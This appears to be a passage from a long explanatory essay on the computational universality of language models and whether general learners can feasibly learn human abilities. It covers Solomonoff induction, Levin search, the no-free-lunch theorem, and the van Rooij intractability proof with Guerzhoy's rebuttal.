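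The pattern-matching code performs part of the computation, which weakens the result, as Schuurmans and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. Their new demonstration needed no separate memory. It used a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s that works on a single string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. The string works like a queue, so every part of it eventually reaches the front.

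Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine into a Lag system, a set of 2,027 rules for rewriting a string of symbols, and put the rules in a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They removed all randomness from the model's output and tested it on every rule, and it applied all of them correctly. Any computation can be done by applying these rules in sequence, so the model can perform any computation if the string can grow without limit.

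It would do so extremely slowly. Each step is a separate call to Gemini, and by their formulas, for a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one square left takes 200 steps and moving it one square right takes 980,400.

The model's intelligence also contributes very little to this universality, almost all of which comes from the loop and the unlimited string. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a 4-gram model could simulate any Turing machine in the same way. A 4-gram model is a table for predicting the next word from the previous three, a technique much older than neural networks.

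In the newest version of this work, *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) cut the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt that gets Meta's Llama 4 to follow them all. They also tested untrained networks with random weights. They left those weights unchanged and trained only a codebook, which translates each symbol into an input for the network and translates its output back. Above a certain size, which differed between designs, these networks also followed every rule.

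They conclude that training makes a model more "programmable", so that people can get the computation they want by asking for it in ordinary language, but doesn't expand what the model can compute. This seems right, but it also means that universality is of little use by itself, since a random network has it and can't answer questions. They also argue that when a model fails at something computable, one can in principle blame the prompt, because some prompt would have worked. Such a prompt does exist, but it might have to contain the whole program, which somebody would have to write.

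### Very long inputs

Qiao and colleagues proved that no single fixed-precision transformer that reads the whole problem at once can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. The codes that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and very small attention weights get rounded to zero.

Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve this, because attention averages over the text, which dilutes each token's influence. In a transformer with L layers, changing one of n tokens changes the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. With two layers, this bound falls 500-fold when the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million. But with 32 layers, the formula without its constant rises at first and doesn't drop back below 1 until the text has about 10⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem therefore limits transformers as text length approaches infinity, but doesn't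 show that large models will have trouble at realistic lengths.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent can be Turing complete at fixed precision. Their agent is a loop in which one transformer selects the next step, another carries it out, and simple tools store the result in memory. They compared the agent with a single model on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The single model had to solve each expression in one reply, with room to reason, while the agent chose one operation at a time, worked it out and replaced it with the result. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the model.

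On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong. With GLM4.5-air, the agent made 126 mathematical errors and the single model made 341, but the agent failed 90 times because its output was cut off or in the wrong format, compared with 11 times for the single model. GLM4.5-air and the other two models tested were fairly weak by current standards, so the exact numbers matter less than the growing gap.

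The proofs make different idealisations:

| System | Precision of its numbers | Text it takes in at once | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Siegelmann and Sontag | unlimited | no window, as two numbers hold the tape | chosen for the proof |
| Transformer, Pérez and colleagues | unlimited | grows with every step | chosen for the proof |
| Transformer with chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal | grows with the logarithm of the length | grows with every step | chosen for the proof |
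| Transformer, Li and Wang | fixed | grows with the memory needed | chosen for the proof |
| Agent made of two transformers | fixed | grows with the memory needed | chosen for the proof |
| Flan-U-PaLM with outside memory | that of the real model | fixed | ordinary training |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 as Lag systems | that of the real model | a fixed prompt and two symbols | ordinary training |
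| Untrained networks as Lag systems | that of the real network | two symbols | random, with a trained codebook |

All of them also assume unlimited time and some form of unlimited memory, as Turing did.

### What is left for sceptics

These results make it hard to argue that neural networks can't represent some human ability. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known arguments against language models by the type of limit they rely on. The proposed limits are that human-level language is uncomputable, that computing it would take an impossible amount of computing resources, that a model couldn't represent it, that a model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data, and that language isn't a computation at all.

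Guerzhoy treats the "stochastic parrot" criticism, which compares language models to n-gram models, as a claim about representation. An n-gram model in ordinary use can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, so if the comparison were accurate, language models couldn't either. But a transformer isn't limited to a short string of preceding words, and even a 4-gram model can add if it has a loop and somewhere to store its work.

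Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a "world model", an internal model of how the world works. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about learning rather than representation, because a large enough network could represent a world model, and the open question is whether training on text would produce one. Guerzhoy was surprised that a large number of the other arguments also turned out to be about learning.

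## Can a general learner find the right program?

A neural network with suitable weights can compute whatever a program can, so the universality argument now depends on step 3, the claim that learning would find those weights. Mathematicians have described an ideal learner that needs little data to learn any computable pattern, but no computer can run it. They have also described a search that a computer can run, but it takes far too long to be practical unless the learner starts with most of the answer.

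### Solomonoff induction

The ideal learner comes from the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one symbol at a time by considering every program that might be producing it:

1. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
2. Drop each program as soon as its output disagrees with the data.
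3. Predict the next symbol with the remaining programs, counting each one according to its weight.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and there are only three programs, with invented lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight | Fits 0101? | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 6 bits | 1/64 | no | |
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | yes | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | yes | 1 |

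The two surviving weights are in the ratio 16 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If it is 0, the third program drops out too.

The weight of a program is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains why this favours patterns by imagining a monkey typing at random. The monkey is more likely to produce Shakespeare's plays on a computer than on a typewriter, because it only has to type a program that prints them, and the regularities in English let that program be shorter than the plays.

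A simplified version, in which the weighted majority decides each prediction, shows why the method learns quickly. Suppose the sequence consists of zeros and ones, and the shortest program that produces it has N bits and therefore a weight of 2⁻ᴺ. The programs are written so that their weights add up to at most 1. Whenever the majority is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong symbol drop out, taking at least half of the remaining weight with them. After m errors, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2⁻ᵐ. The right program never drops out, so the remaining weight is always at least 2⁻ᴺ, and there can be at most N errors, however long the sequence is.

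*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding bound for processes that involve chance. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each symbol, added up over all symbols. Over an infinite sequence, the expected total error is at most K ln 2, where K is the description length of the process, the number of bits in the shortest program that generates it. For a 1,000-bit process, the bound is about 693. Because the total is finite, the predicted probabilities must eventually come very close to the true ones.

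The bound assumes only that some program generates the data, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes as "a very weak assumption". If step 1 of the universality argument is true, human behaviour satisfies this assumption. The amount of data needed isn't a serious obstacle, because the bound grows only in proportion to the program's description length.

Description length depends on the programming language. Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that changing the language adds or removes at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data are. But that number can be large. In a language with a built-in command for recognising faces, a face recogniser is a very short program. The choice of language therefore gives even this learner some prior knowledge.

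No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs, and determining which of them will never print another symbol would require solving the halting problem. A computer can only approximate it by limiting the programs' length and running time.

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action with an ideal agent called AIXI. The agent considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions, with the same weights as before. It works out how much reward each possible plan would bring under each program, averages the results by weight, and takes the first action of the best plan. Nothing in AIXI is specific to any task, so it is a very pure example of a general learner. It is also uncomputable. And while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, an agent's observations depend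 on its actions, so it doesn't find out what is behind a door it never opens.

### Levin search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a way for a computer to search through programs. The method works on problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number.

Hutter explains Levin search by starting with two algorithms, when nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed and stopping at the first answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search runs all programs at once, giving a program of L bits a share 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time, and stops when one of them prints an answer that passes the check. If a program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, the search takes about 2ᴸ × t steps. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a factor of 2ᴸ⁺¹ for a version that runs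 the programs one after another.

The factor is the same for large problems as for small ones, so theorists can say that Levin search is as fast as the best algorithm, up to a constant. But the constant is enormous:

| Bits to find | Slowdown factor | Search time if the right program takes a millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 | 10¹² | 35 years |
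| 60 | 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹⁰ years |

A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, and a program for a human ability would surely be far longer. But if earlier learning leaves only 40 bits of the 1,000-bit program to find, a thousand computers could do the search in 13 days.

Earlier learning can have this effect because the weights don't have to depend on length. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version of Levin search that can use any probabilities. If the searcher gives the right program a probability P in advance, the slowdown is about 1/P. Suppose the 1,000-bit program consists of four 250-bit routines, and the learner already has a library of 1,024 routines that includes them. Picking each routine takes 10 bits, so the learner has to find only 40 bits.

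The learner still needs a way to get the library, and finding even one of its routines from nothing would mean a factor of 10⁷⁵. But it could build the program in pieces. Twenty-five searches for 40 bits each have a combined factor of about 3 × 10¹³, compared with 10³⁰¹ for finding all 1,000 bits at once. This works only if the learner can check each piece before searching for the next. Hutter credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants of Levin search, which used similar methods, such as training on problems of increasing difficulty and reusing routines from easier ones.

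What a general method can learn in practice depends mostly on its prior knowledge, which may come from its designers, earlier tasks or data that people have produced. For many human abilities, it is also hard to check whether a program is right. Multiplication is easy to check, but there is no quick test of whether a program would converse as a person does in every situation, so the learner can only compare the program's behavior with examples.

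### No free lunch

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a well-known theorem about learning from examples that seems to show that no learner is better than any other. It applies when there are finitely many inputs and c possible labels, and every function from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and predicts the labels of the rest. Its expected error rate on the unseen inputs is exactly 1 − 1/c, or one half when there are two labels, regardless of its method and which examples it saw.

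The result follows because, when all functions are equally likely, the labels of seen inputs carry no information about the others. For example, three bits give eight possible inputs. After a learner has seen the labels of five, there are eight equally likely ways to label the other three with zeros and ones. Any set of three guesses gets all three right under one of these labellings, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under one. The average is 1.5 correct guesses for every learner, including one that picks the theory with the worst record so far.

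The theorem is sound, but it assumes a very strange world. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions that assign one of two labels to each 20-bit input, and fewer than one in 10³¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them has a program of 1,000 bits or less. A function chosen at random would almost certainly be a table with no pattern, and people couldn't learn it either.

Bloem replies that the theorem no longer applies if we assume that the data come from a computational process with some randomness. Under this broad assumption, Solomonoff's weights do better than guessing. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, draws on the philosopher David Hume to observe that if learning from experience works, this is a contingent fact about our universe. Bloem's reply is convincing against the claim that the theorem rules out general learners, though Goldfeder, Wyder and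 colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also use the theorem to argue that true generality is infeasible. But the reply doesn't help with the amount of computation the search requires.

The theorem does rule out learning without assumptions. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data to others. Solomonoff induction is biased towards short programs. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, have a more specific bias. They apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, on the assumption that an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 picture to every unit in a grid of the same size takes 100 million weights, while a single 3 × 3 filter that slides across the picture has nine.

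This bias helped researchers make their breakthrough in recognising photographs, but it would be useless on images with scrambled pixels. Guerzhoy uses the example to argue against a claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable, since a suitable bias may succeed where a blind search would fail. That doesn't mean anyone knows a suitable bias for every human ability.

Ordinary networks also have a helpful bias that nobody designed. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several studies that found that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. If the world is full of simple patterns, such a network is more likely to start its search near a function that fits them.

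### What gradient descent can learn

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by trying out programs. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, then moves all the weights slightly, each in the direction that reduces the error. Full gradient descent averages over all the examples before each move, while stochastic gradient descent uses one example or a small batch.

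*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, a network of polynomial size can also learn it by stochastic gradient descent. Training takes polynomially many steps and reaches practically the same accuracy, even with some noise in the updates.

Abbe and Sandon's theorem falls short of proving step 3 because its set-up is artificial. Real networks start with random weights, but Abbe and Sandon construct starting weights that make the network emulate another learning algorithm, so that each update carries out part of that algorithm's work. These weights contain a way of learning the target function, though not the function itself. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) reaches a related result with specially built error measures, which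 make gradient descent trace the steps of a Turing machine. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a good learning algorithm with a network that imitates it. Their theorem is useful because it shows that any general proof that deep learning must fail would need further assumptions about how people train networks.

Parity functions show how much the set-up matters. The output of a parity function depends on whether a hidden set of positions in a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The learner has to work out the hidden set from example strings and their outputs. Algebra makes this easy, because each example is a linear equation. For strings of 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

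Gradient descent has trouble because a nearly correct guess is no better than a bad one. If a guess includes one extra position, its output is wrong for exactly half of all strings. So there is no slope to follow towards the right set among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Abbe and Sandon measure this with "cross-predictability", the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For parities of 100 bits it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. They proved that when cross-predictability is this small, full gradient descent with a little noise can't do noticeably better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps, whatever the starting weights.

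If the learner knows that the hidden set has only three positions, there are 161,700 possibilities and gradient descent can succeed. With 50 positions, there are about 10²⁹. The stochastic method can learn even the hard parities, but the proof uses specially constructed starting weights. Parity is therefore a gap in what ordinary training can do. It is a weak objection to the universality argument, however, because a person looking at random strings would also need algebra to find the hidden set.

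### Learning from intermediate steps

Hard functions become much easier if the training data show the working. Suppose that the hidden set is positions 2, 3 and 5, and that a teacher writes down after every bit whether the count so far is even (0) or odd (1):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

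The running result changes at positions 2 and 5, so those are in the hidden set. It stays the same at positions 1 and 4 although the input there is 1, so those aren't. Positions 3 and 6 remain unknown, and another example or two would probably settle them. Even with 100 positions, a dozen random examples would very likely be enough, because the learner can solve a hundred small problems instead of one huge one, like the searcher who looks for 40 bits at a time.

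Eran Malach proved in 2023 that even very simple next-token predictors can learn to compute any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if their training data include suitable intermediate steps. The predictors in his proof choose each token with a linear function of the preceding text.

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict, step by step, the execution of randomly generated programs in MicroPy, a simplified programming language. The transformer could then execute programs that people had written, including ones for binary multiplication and solving logic puzzles, although these were very different from its training programs. So ordinary training can find weights that work as a universal computer, at least with scaffolding that keeps the step-by-step working short enough for the context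 window. But the transformer learned to run programs it was given, which is much easier than finding them.

Somebody also has to supply the steps. In the parity example, the teacher must know the hidden set to write down the running result. People write down their working in arithmetic and proofs, and Guerzhoy points out that including it in the data may make learning easier. But nobody can write down the steps by which they recognise a face or parse a sentence. People most often propose innate modules for these abilities, so the steps are least available for the abilities where the argument most needs them. A learner could look for its own steps by trial and error, but then it is searching again, and the time this takes depends on how likely it already was to find steps that work.

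### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. If the training data are the outputs of randomly chosen programs, the best possible predictor of those data is Solomonoff's weighted mixture. A network that predicted them well enough would have to behave like the mixture, without running any programs itself.

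The researchers generated random programs in a tiny universal language with seven instructions, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Each program produced a sequence of at most 256 symbols. They trained several types of network, in three sizes, to predict the next symbol, and each network saw 64 million sequences in training. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so a network had to work out the pattern in a new sequence from the symbols it had already seen.

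Larger networks made better predictions, and all network types did better than a rough benchmark calculated from the programs themselves. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory suggests. The researchers also tested the networks on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Transformers trained only on random programs did only slightly better on these than random guessing.

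In a separate test, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on a simpler family of sequences for which an exact optimal predictor is known. The largest transformer matched this predictor on sequences of the length used in training, but transformers did badly on sequences four times as long. The researchers do not claim that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

One practical problem is that most random programs do nothing interesting. Researchers got 137 times as many interesting programs by changing how they sampled them. They proved that under mild conditions such changes preserve universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. The choice of programs can therefore greatly affect how fast a network learns without changing what it could learn in the limit.

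Bloem generated training data with randomly weighted networks instead of random programs, and fed some of the output back through other random networks to add more structure. A transformer trained on this data predicted six simple datasets better than chance without further training, and larger transformers did better. Training the transformer on real data afterward was also faster than starting from scratch.

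In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained one network, the learner, to predict the output of programs written by another, the generator. Both networks start with random weights. The generator is rewarded for programs that continue what the learner has recently been learning. The researchers had considered rewarding programs that were hard to predict, but a generator could earn that reward by writing programs that print random noise.

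The learner's predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computing, although neither network trained on any of these. (The researchers did use some natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.) Learners trained on programs from a fixed distribution improved far more slowly. The difference also shows up in the programs themselves:

| Output | First round in which the generator produced it | Expected first round with the fixed distribution |
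|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic sequence, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | about 105 |
| Geometric sequence, such as 1, 3, 9, 27 | 256 | more than 53,000 |
| Fibonacci sequence | 512 | more than 53,000 |

Both methods searched the same universal space of programs, so universality can't explain the difference. A third set of learners, trained on artificial grammars, did better than self-play on text and computer code but worse on images, music and speech. One would expect this from a stronger inductive bias, which helps on the kinds of data it fits.

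These experiments used small networks, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Self-play also can't teach facts about a particular world, such as what English words mean. Cowsik and colleagues see it as a possible addition to natural data, not a replacement.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that in experiments like that of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the structure comes from the program generator, not the training objective. The self-play results support this, because the learners had the same objective in each case and the choice of programs made the difference. This counts against attributing what networks learn entirely to the training objective, but it doesn't show that they can't learn general methods of prediction from suitable data.

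### From random programs to human data

Ordinary language models learn from data people produce, such as books, code and conversations. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that this data fits the tasks people care about much better than random programs do. In Levin search terms, training on human text gives useful programs a far higher starting probability.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, argues that predicting such varied text trains a model to infer what kind of process produced the text it is given. An ideal model would weigh the possible processes as probability theory prescribes. Real models have limited capacity and imperfect training, and the review cites tests in which leading language models systematically departed from this ideal.

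Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much such imperfections matter. Let η be the number of bits by which a model's total prediction loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. The model's extra squared error, averaged over all processes in proportion to their weights, is at most 0.69η. For a single process of description length K, however, the extra error can be of the order of η × 2ᴷ. If η = 0.01 and K = 40, the ideal predictor's squared error is at most 28, but the imperfect model's could be around 10 billion.

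This can happen because a rare process may begin with a string of symbols that almost no other process produces. If a model guessed randomly after that string, its average score would barely change, but it would fail on the rare process every time. A model could therefore have an excellent average score and still lack a human ability that is rare in its training data.

The remedy is to make the ability more common in the training data. Li and Teng show that if a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the average extra error on that family is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. At a share of 1%, this is about 7 + 100η, however long the programs for those tasks are. But whoever assembles the data has to know in advance which abilities matter and have examples of them.

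## Is learning a human mind from examples intractable?

A general learner with the wrong assumptions can face a hopeless search. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the much stronger claim that no method can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time. They accept that human cognition is a form of computation (step 1 of the universality argument) and that a suitable program exists. They deny that learning would find the program (step 3), and offer a mathematical proof.

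### NP-hard problems

Suppose a host must choose party guests under conditions such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". Anyone can quickly check whether a guest list meets all the conditions, but finding such a list may be much harder, because 100 possible guests allow 2¹⁰⁰ lists. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, where "quick" means in polynomial time. If the two classes were the same, some algorithm could easily solve enormous sudoku puzzles, break the best encryption and prove theorems automatically (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

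A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The party problem is NP-hard, so if P and NP are different, no method can solve every case of it in polynomial time.

Particular cases can still be easy. If each condition mentions only two guests, the host can plan a party for thousands. Given the condition "Anna comes or Ben comes", leaving Anna out forces the host to invite Ben, which may force a decision about Carla, and so on. If this chain ends in a contradiction, the host goes back and invites Anna. When conditions mention three guests, a host who leaves Anna out must still choose between two options, and the choices multiply.

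### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect any number of examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors or sampling bias. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proof also holds if every program Ingenia considers runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty doesn't come from slow programs.

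They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would do so, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program's probability must exceed that of a random guess. This margin must be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d when n is large. The learning method may fail most of the time, as long as its probability of finding such a program is also non-negligible.

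The theorem's bar for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which 16 are human-like in each situation, so that a random guess succeeds 1.56% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.57% of the time. The method needs to find such a program in only 1 run out of 10,000. Saying that an AI only has to be roughly like a person therefore doesn't answer the theorem.

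### The proof

The proof relies on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies examples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of these statements is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to say which case holds. In the second case, the best program's advantage over a coin toss is tiny. For strings of 10,000 bits, the limit on that advantage could be about 10⁻³⁰.

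The two cases are very different but hard to tell apart. Someone who already had the perfect program could confirm the first case by testing it on fresh examples, but without it they may have to search through about 2ᵏ programs. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that telling the two cases apart is intractable.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

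1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are only two behaviours, so a random guess is right half the time.
2. Run the learning method on the examples, with the program's length limited to k bits.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best score.
5. If the best score is clearly above 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats a coin toss.

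If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find a program that beats chance. For example, if it succeeds in 1% of runs, 500 runs will include a success more than 99% of the time. If the successful program beats chance by one percentage point, testing each run's program on a few hundred thousand fresh examples will distinguish that success from luck. If no perfect program exists, the method can't return a program that clearly beats chance, because no program short enough for it to return does.

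The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially, so the whole procedure would quickly solve an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on the unproved assumption that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that today's AI systems, however impressive they look, must be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" and not much like a human mind. They apply the argument to single abilities such as language and perception too, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, since a fast way to learn the pieces and put them together would be a fast way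 to learn the whole. If an AI seems very human-like, they think its testers haven't been critical enough.

### Human behaviour is one distribution

In a reply posted in 2024 and published in 2026, Guerzhoy argues that the proof and the conclusion are about different problems. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with examples that come from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer could sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance, which would make it useless in the second step of the procedure above.

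The paper's appendix does require a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", meaning however likely each example is. The proof can work with this requirement, but it then shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples, which theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

Since the proof uses no facts about people, Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it in 2012. A defender of the proof could say that the network succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy adds an example that is certainly easy, telling dark images from bright ones. The learner only has to average the brightness of the pixels and find the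 cut-off.

The condition is so weak that the same point holds for human behaviour itself. Suppose a program has to predict the next character that a person types in English, out of 26 letters and a space. A random guess is right one time in 27. A program that always guesses a space is right about one time in six, however long the preceding text is, so it beats chance by a non-negligible margin. It is useless as a model of a typist, but it meets the condition that the theorem supposedly shows to be intractable.

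Van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that their proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary data, because a computer has to be able to sample the data efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this requirement excludes far too little. It would still allow a source of ungrammatical gibberish, whereas human chess moves follow the rules of chess and photographs are highly structured. He compares the argument to claiming that a particular puzzle is hard because puzzles of that type are NP-hard in general. The particular puzzle may be easy, for example if each condition on the host's guest list has only two names.

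He also rejects the claim that, because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the theorem gives a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Ingenia has perfect data, which makes the job easier than a real engineer's, but must also cope with every possible source of data, which may make it much harder.

Guerzhoy's objection shows that the proof fails as an argument about human minds. But he doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. The theorem is still a good reply to anyone who thinks one general method could learn everything computable in a reasonable time. It doesn't refute Hassabis's claim about general systems, but only because that claim sets no limit on time, memory or data.

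### Functions that really are hard to learn

Cryptographers design functions that nobody can learn from examples. The one-time pad is the simplest. To encrypt the message 1011 with the secret random pad 0110, the sender flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1, which gives 1101. The sender uses a new pad for every message. To a learner who sees the messages but not the pads, every output is equally likely, so even unlimited computing wouldn't help it predict the next output.

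Most modern ciphers instead reuse a short key. Suppose a program scrambles its inputs with a secret 128-bit key. The program is short and fast, and a few pairs of inputs and outputs are usually enough to determine the key, so an ideal learner such as Solomonoff induction would need very little data. But for a good cipher, nobody knows a way to find the key that is much faster than trying the keys one by one. At a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take about 11 trillion years.

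One could try to repair van Rooij and colleagues' proof by finding functions like this in human behaviour, since people can encrypt messages and follow many other algorithms with pen and paper. Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with this approach. People have small working memories, so they usually write down intermediate steps, which a learner could study. It is also far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. They may use only well-known algorithms or close variants of them, which a learner could pick up from Python code if the training data include it.

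If somebody hides the key and all the intermediate steps, learning will fail. A person couldn't learn to predict the outputs either, so this isn't a human ability that a general learner would have to match. A hard-to-learn function would support the original paper's conclusion only if people do learn it.

### Belief revision and the frame problem

In 2000 Fodor raised a different worry about complexity in ordinary thinking. On his theory, a mental module, such as the one for parsing sentences, uses only a limited store of information. But when people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant. Someone who finds water on the kitchen floor may think of the dog's bowl, last night's storm, or a neighbour's remark about the pipes. Nobody could list in advance which beliefs will matter. Checking every combination would take too long, because even 100 beliefs have 2¹⁰⁰ possible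 combinations.

Guerzhoy describes this as an argument from the frame problem, which is intractable in general. The frame problem is, roughly, how to work out what an event changes and what it leaves alone without checking every fact. Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads him as claiming only that human-level language may be intractable to compute.

In an earlier paper, *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people solve problems like this in general. People exercise most everyday abilities within fractions of a second, or minutes at most. They argue that a theory is therefore probably wrong if it says that such an ability consists in computing an NP-hard function.

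Being a physical object doesn't exempt the brain from this limit. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles quickly solve the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network connecting a set of points, and that proteins solve another NP-hard problem when they fold. The 2014 paper reports that such claims have always proved unfounded. There is also no known fast method for solving NP-hard problems with quantum computers or analogue neural networks.

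If the general frame problem has no fast solution, people must be doing something easier. Presumably they overlook many relevant beliefs, and a machine could match them while overlooking many too. Fodor was right that nobody knew how people find the relevant beliefs as often as they do. But a learner might acquire this skill without anyone being able to describe it, so the worry becomes whether learning can produce it.

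### Scepticism about learning

Many of the other arguments in Guerzhoy's 2026 classification are also doubts about learning. His readings of some well-known ones are:

| Argument | What Guerzhoy takes it to claim |
|---|---|
| Noam Chomsky and colleagues: children learn language from very little data | models can't learn it to a human level (one possible reading) |
| Emily Bender and Alexander Koller: models that know only text won't be accurate about the world | models can't learn it from feasible data |
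| Judea Pearl: intelligence requires reasoning about the effects of interventions | models can't learn it from feasible data |
| Gary Marcus: human-level language requires reasoning with symbols | models can't represent it, or it is intractable for neural networks |
| Chomsky and colleagues: true intelligence is capable of moral thinking | human-level language isn't a computation (the charitable reading) |

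In 2020, Bender and Koller noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 couldn't properly complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" and argued that no model trained purely on text could do so. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, completed it correctly. Guerzhoy suggests that either larger models could learn more than their critics expected or text alone can teach a model something like a picture of the world. Claims about what models can't learn are therefore risky without a proof. Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level language system ever appears, someone will demonstrate it before anyone proves it is possible.

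### The argument from evolution

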